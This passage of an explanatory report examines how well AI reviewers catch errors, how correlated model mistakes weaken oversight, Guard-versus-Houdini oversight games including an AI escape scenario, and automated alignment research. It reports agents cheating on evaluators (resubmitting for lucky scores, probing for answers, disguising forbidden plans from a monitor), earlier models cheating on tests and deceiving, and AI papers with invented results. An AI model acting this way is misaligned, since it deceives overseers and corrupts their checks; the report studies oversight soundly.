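Jiang and colleagues then asked the models only to detect fabrication, in a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The o3 model caught 98% of the fabrications but also flagged 84% of the real papers, so it would have cleared only about nine of the 100 papers, one of them fabricated. GPT-4.1 had the opposite problem and caught only 24% of the fabrications.

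These models are now old and were given only the finished papers. A person without the code and logs might also have believed the invented results, but the study had no human reviewers for comparison. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that AI review systems, including its own, still often fail under deliberate manipulation, which suggests that the weakness has lasted. Slop involves no such intent, but a false claim of completed work can look the same whether or not it is deliberate.

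### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and 20% still get through. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

Here *m* is the share of errors each reviewer misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors and the correlation is 0.6, both miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%. The second reviewer then catches only about a third of the errors the first one missed, compared with four-fifths if their misses were independent.

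Zubeldia and colleagues found that this correlation ranged from 0.2 to 0.54 across six set-ups on the astrophysics papers. If two reviewers each missed 20% of errors, correlations in that range would mean that 7% to 13% of all errors got past both. Skepthical and Claude Code were almost independent on numerical and citation errors, where they used different methods. One had to read the cited papers, and the other wrote its own programs to check the numbers. Varying the method may therefore help more than adding another model.

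A large panel of AI judges can be worth only a few independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. By a standard formula, *k* judges with an average error correlation of ρ are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, which for this panel is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case.

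### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 models on multiple-choice questions. The comparison has to allow for accuracy, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A simple measure of similarity is:

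(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models were actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. Independent models score 0, and models that always succeed and fail together score 1. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

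In one study, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. AI judges also favoured models similar to themselves. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

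Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Some of this agreement could come from faulty answer keys, which would count two models as sharing an error when both were right. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from research papers.

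Later tests on other tasks had mostly similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the leading models were more accurate judges than open-weight models but shared more of their errors. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, about the same as between two Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a leading judge and an open-weight one. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), seven models made simulated trading decisions, and the more capable ones departed from sound pricing in more similar ways. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an error correlation of only 0.12 between its two best models, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.90 among weaker models.

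People's errors seem to be less correlated than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Human reviewers may therefore be worth keeping even if each catches fewer errors than a model does.

Reviewers' mistakes can become more similar even as fewer errors go undetected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reviewers each miss 20% of errors with a correlation of 0.3, so 8.8% get past both. Their successors each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.6, so 6.4% get past both. Each reviewer's miss rate has halved, but the share of errors that both miss has fallen by only about a quarter, so review has improved less than the individual rates suggest. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, assumes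 that progress follows this pattern, removing individual errors faster than shared ones.

### Games between overseers and opponents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how a difference in capability affects oversight. They had models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch an opponent, called "Houdini", that tries to escape detection. Each model has two scores in each game, one for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is:

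1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score)/400))

Equal scores give the Guard a 50% chance. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general capability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In their model, a player's score in a game rises linearly with general capability, except at the very bottom and top. The slope can differ between the two roles, and this determines whether oversight keeps pace. Suppose each point of general capability adds one point to Houdini's score but only half a point to the Guard's. If both models improve by 400 points in general capability, Houdini's score rises by 200 points more than the Guard's, and the Guard's chance of winning a previously even contest falls to 24%.

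The Guard gained more from capability than Houdini did in three of the four games: a debate, the party game Mafia and a role-play about an AI trying to escape from a company. Houdini gained more in the fourth, where it had to hide a harmful flaw in a program. But stronger Houdinis did better in that game only because more of their flaws worked. Their working flaws were no more likely to fool the Guard, which is some evidence against the view that stronger models' errors are always subtler.

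Engels and colleagues also estimated the chance of success for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed. For a final opponent 400 general points above the first Guard, the estimated chance was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws and 9.4% in the escape game. The debate figure is barely better than guessing, since a judge picking at random is right half the time. Nobody ran such a chain, so all four figures are extrapolated from the fitted lines. The estimated chances fall further as the final opponent gets stronger.

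The games leave out much of what makes research hard to review. Each game ends with a winner, but it may take years to learn whether a reviewer was right to accept a paper. Houdini is prompted to deceive, while an author of slop may be trying to help. The programs were short, and people could often easily spot the hidden flaws. The calculation for the chain treats its steps as independent, although successive models may share blind spots.

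### Is checking easier than producing?

Confirming a reported error is often easier than finding it. PAT exposed a false claim in a paper on Banach spaces by constructing a counterexample, which a mathematician can check without repeating the search. Approving a whole paper is harder, because the reviewer has to rule out errors everywhere. Jayaram and colleagues note that reading a dense proof line by line can take a person days.

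How much easier checking is depends on the claim. These are rough judgements:

| Claim | What the reviewer has to do | Easier than producing it? |
|---|---|---|
| The percentages in a table add up | Redo the arithmetic | Yes |
| A cited paper supports a statement | Find the paper and read it | Yes |
| A theorem is true | Follow every step, or find a counterexample | Usually, especially with a formal proof |
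| An experiment ran as described | Compare the paper with the code and logs | Yes, if the author supplies them |
| A new method beats the old one | Rerun both several times | Often not, because this can cost as much as the original work |
| A result is new | Search the literature | Often not |
| An experiment on a small model applies to a much larger one | Judge the argument without a direct test | Often not |

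The evidence that AI reviewers are improving comes mainly from the first three rows of the table. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, the best AI reviewers caught 91% of planted numerical errors in both fields, and between 76% and 91% of mathematical ones. For citation errors, the best rates were 47% and 60%. The test left out novelty, missing controls and questions of interpretation, which generally have no clear right answer.

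Missing controls are especially hard to catch when reviewers work through a paper claim by claim. If a drug trial had no untreated group for comparison, every sentence in the paper could still be accurate and every calculation correct, so the reviewer would have to notice that the group was missing.

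## Does the improvement carry over to alignment research?

Better models already do useful alignment research when a test can score the result. There is little evidence about how well they do work that no test can score, such as judging whether a new system is safe. No 2026 measurement of the error rate in AI-written alignment research was found, though one may exist, so evidence from other fields has to be used instead.

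### Three kinds of alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For "number-go-up" research, they check whether a precise measure improved. For "normal science", they check whether a hypothesis fits the data and ask what it predicts. For "conceptual research", experiments and formal methods don't help much, so people can only think about the work and argue about it.

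The examples below follow Carlsmith's, and the last column is what his definitions imply.

| Kind of work | Example from alignment | How an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Training a model to be less sycophantic | The score doesn't improve on new questions |
| Normal science | Testing whether a debate between two AIs helps a judge find the right answer | A prediction fails, or another team gets a different result |
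| Conceptual research | Arguing that a safety plan covers every serious way a model could go wrong | Someone thinks of a case it missed, or the harm happens |

A piece of work can move between categories as new tests become available. Carlsmith counts the original 2018 proposal for AI debate as conceptual, but researchers can now run debates between models and measure the results. In a comment on the essay, he adds that an idea may take a lot of conceptual thinking to invent and still be easy to test.

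Carlsmith expects empirical alignment research to be about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology, where scientists have a good record of reaching agreement. Alignment researchers can also rerun a model and change any part of it at will, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people have argued about philosophy and the future for a long time without settling much. People also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

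He hopes that empirical work comes first. AI systems that do it well could test ways of evaluating conceptual research, such as debate, or study how far a model's good behaviour on checkable tasks extends to other tasks. He is cautiously optimistic that this would be enough to build an AI researcher as good as the best human ones. But he accepts that the final case for trusting such a system is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk.

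Researchers can also try to turn harder work into number-go-up work. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* discusses AI agents that investigate other models for worrying behaviour. The developers measured how often the agents succeeded over many runs, then changed the agents' tools to see which ones helped. In a reply to the post, one critic objects that great science often comes from new ways of thinking that can't be compared numerically with the old ones. An auditing score can show which tool finds more of a known problem, but not whether researchers are looking for the right problems.

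### Ten problems with a score

The most direct evidence on automated alignment research comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that make small open models behave better. (This is a different Chen from the one who led *MLR-Bench*.) They targeted ten failures:

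| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that has been disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
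| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of pursuing the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate evaluator. All five could see one another's results and code.

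Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on. The score for a benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 90% would have closed three-quarters of its gap. The evaluator then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its ordinary average would be 57%, but its geometric mean would be 40%. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

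Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held up in Petri, a tool that tests a model's behaviour in multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

These checks matter because a score can mislead. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to other tests.

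### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method outperformed the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

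The conditions favored the agents, who could learn from each result and try again, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would still tend to be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

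On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of six human proposals. Its headline figures make the difference look especially large, with the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of all six proposals.

The study did show that the agents could find useful methods without human guidance. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

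### What people still had to judge

The study belongs in Carlsmith's first category. The agents read the literature and wrote papers, as in normal science, but their success depended on benchmark scores. People had already chosen which failures to study and which benchmarks to measure them with. If a benchmark meant to measure deception measures something else, an agent can score well on it without making progress on deception.

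Chen and colleagues mostly agree. They caution that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that the benchmarks are only stand-ins for how a model behaves in use. They didn't test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, or whether the methods damaged abilities outside the three areas they measured. Some failures are also too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The paper has a more cautious title than the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and omits the blog version's claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

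The set-up also removed some opportunities for slop. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and an AI monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from that description. Such mismatches were common in the papers Opus 4.8 wrote for Lee and colleagues, but here the monitor would have stopped an obvious one before it reached the evaluator.

Another monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The 2.4% excludes honest mistakes, so it isn't an error rate. The monitor also ran on Opus 4.8, so it may share blind spots with the agents it monitored.

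In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The trained model closed 65% of the gap on Petri, close to the 72% that the released Opus 4.8 closed. This looks like the start of a plan in which each model helps align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, which makes the score weaker evidence here than in the main experiment, where Petri was an independent check.

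### Do models inherit their trainers' mistakes?

Nobody knows how to align superintelligence. Critics say that if people who can't do this research train a model to do it, the model will learn to produce whatever those people mistakenly approve of.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in February 2025 that safety researchers should aim to replace themselves with AI agents and leave superintelligence to those agents. Carlsmith has a similar goal. It suggests an answer to the critics:

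1. The first AI researchers only have to be as good as the best human ones.
2. People can judge work at that level, because they already judge one another's.
3. So people can train such a model without passing on more mistakes than they make themselves.
4. The model can then work out how to align its successors, just as human researchers would have done, but much faster.

The first step makes the problem much easier, but models don't gain all their capabilities at the same time. A model might write more persuasively than any human researcher before its judgement is as good as theirs.

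Carlsmith offers some support for the second step by arguing that anyone who believes humans could solve alignment by themselves must also believe they could recognise a solution. But he notes that people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research. They have less evidence of this for an AI, so they have to rely more on the work itself.

The third step is partly a question for experiments. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied what happens when a weak model trains a stronger one. They used this measure:

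gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

Here, the best possible score is what the student gets if it trains on correct answers. Suppose that score is 80% and the teacher scores 60%. If a student that learns only from the teacher also scores 60%, it has recovered none of the 20-point gap, as the critics would predict. If it scores 75%, it has recovered three-quarters.

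The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents recovered 97% in five days, which shows that a student model doesn't have to inherit all its teacher's mistakes.

But the result depended on having the right answers, which the evaluator used to score each attempt. The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. For example, an agent could change its answer to one question, resubmit everything and learn from the score which answer was right. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Human mistakes about alignment may also be more systematic than a small model's mistakes about chatbot answers,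 which would make them harder for a student model to avoid.

Even if the third step holds, the fourth only runs more copies of an AI with the same judgement for longer. Carlsmith considers training an AI to imitate a top researcher, whom he calls Bob. If the training worked perfectly, a laboratory could run a thousand copies of Bob. They would do far more research than he could, but any mistake he would never notice could appear in all of it.

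### "Increasingly looks solvable"

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic, writing in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". In early 2025, he worried that more reinforcement learning would make models deceptive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception. But later models did much better in automated audits, and fairly simple changes to training nearly eliminated some kinds of harmful behaviour.

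Leike thinks people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, so they don't have to align superintelligence directly. He expects they can read and understand the model's work because it is in their own field. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code, so he expects the rest of the transition to be gradual.

He also acknowledges the main gap in this case. His team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, a category in which he includes automated alignment research, but made little progress. To get around this, he suggests that researchers could choose projects with measurable results, write detailed marking criteria for other projects, or let models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments.

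Repeating experiments won't expose most systematic errors, though, and someone still has to recognise the good ideas among many. Leike replies that decisions requiring research taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. That may be true, but one poor decision about what to measure can waste months of competent work.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that current alignment is not good enough for an automated alignment researcher to take over alignment research, because problems such as dishonesty and reward hacking remain unsolved.

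### Mistakes that run through the whole project

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote Bowkis and colleagues' paper on undetected errors, replied to Leike in the comments. He is optimistic that AI will speed up alignment research in the near term, but he has three worries about what he calls correlated fuzzy errors.

His first concern is that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and much of that protection would disappear if one model, or a few similar ones, did most of the research. Leike shares this concern, but he expects people to keep reviewing the important results for a while and to adjust their instructions when they notice a shared error. This works only for errors they notice. In Anthropic's later study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy relied on the same published technique, which suggests how similar the research could be.

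Pfau's second worry is that routine work requires fuzzy judgements too, not just a few big decisions. An agent that writes an ordinary piece of code also decides what to plot and which odd results to mention, and nobody can check every such choice. Leike answers that most of these choices don't matter much.

Both could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project contains 1,000 small judgements, only ten of which could change its conclusion. If a model gets each judgement wrong 5% of the time, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one of those ten wrong. The reviewer doesn't know in advance which ten to check. The faulty check that reported 41 of 41 runs complete began with a similarly minor choice.

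Finally, Pfau thinks these errors may become more common as models move beyond what people can do. A model can learn what a clear explanation looks like from the many that people have written, but there are no such examples for research that no human understands. Leike replies that a human-level researcher doesn't need to go far beyond human examples, and that laboratories can collect more from their own staff. The automated researcher would then have to work out how to go further. Pfau counters that an agent that reads and writes years' worth of research in a week may develop good instincts that it can't explain. People would then have to either trust those instincts or give up much of the agent's speed.

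Neither of them cites measurements of how often such errors occur.

### What other fields can tell us

The closest thing to a direct comparison involves Claude Opus 4.8, which beat experienced researchers' ideas when it had benchmarks to improve on. When Kirgis and colleagues gave it two open-ended questions about AI, it did all the engineering but abandoned reasonable ideas after small tests, and reviewers rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a small sample, and neither was about aligning a powerful system. Still, this is what we would expect if a model's skill at scored research exceeded its judgement.

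Evidence from computational science is probably a good guide to how truthfully agents report alignment experiments, because both kinds of work produce code, logs and a paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that, on Lee and colleagues' problems, GPT-6 Astra failed none of the criteria for whether the paper matched the code. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 16%, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%, and the other six agents failed between 56% and 84%. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its perfect record deserves some caution. Still, the newer agents would probably describe an alignment experiment more accurately than the older ones, though they might still choose the wrong experiment or draw the wrong lesson from it.

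Mathematics is a weaker guide because a proof is valid if every step is, whereas a safety assessment can be wrong even if each experiment behind it is sound. We therefore can't infer how often models would misjudge safety from how often they write false proofs. The way those proofs fail may be more relevant. If training teaches a model to hide the hardest step of a proof behind a confident citation, the model could do the same in an argument about safety, where a reviewer would find the gap harder to see.

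None of this shows whether errors in conceptual alignment research are becoming rarer or more common. Researchers could investigate this with questions that were once conceptual but have recently become testable. They could ask several generations of models to argue for an answer without access to the new results, have experts review the arguments, and compare the arguments and reviews with the experimental results. The results would have to be too recent to be in the models' training data, so there might be few suitable questions. Those questions could also be easier than the ones nobody can test yet.
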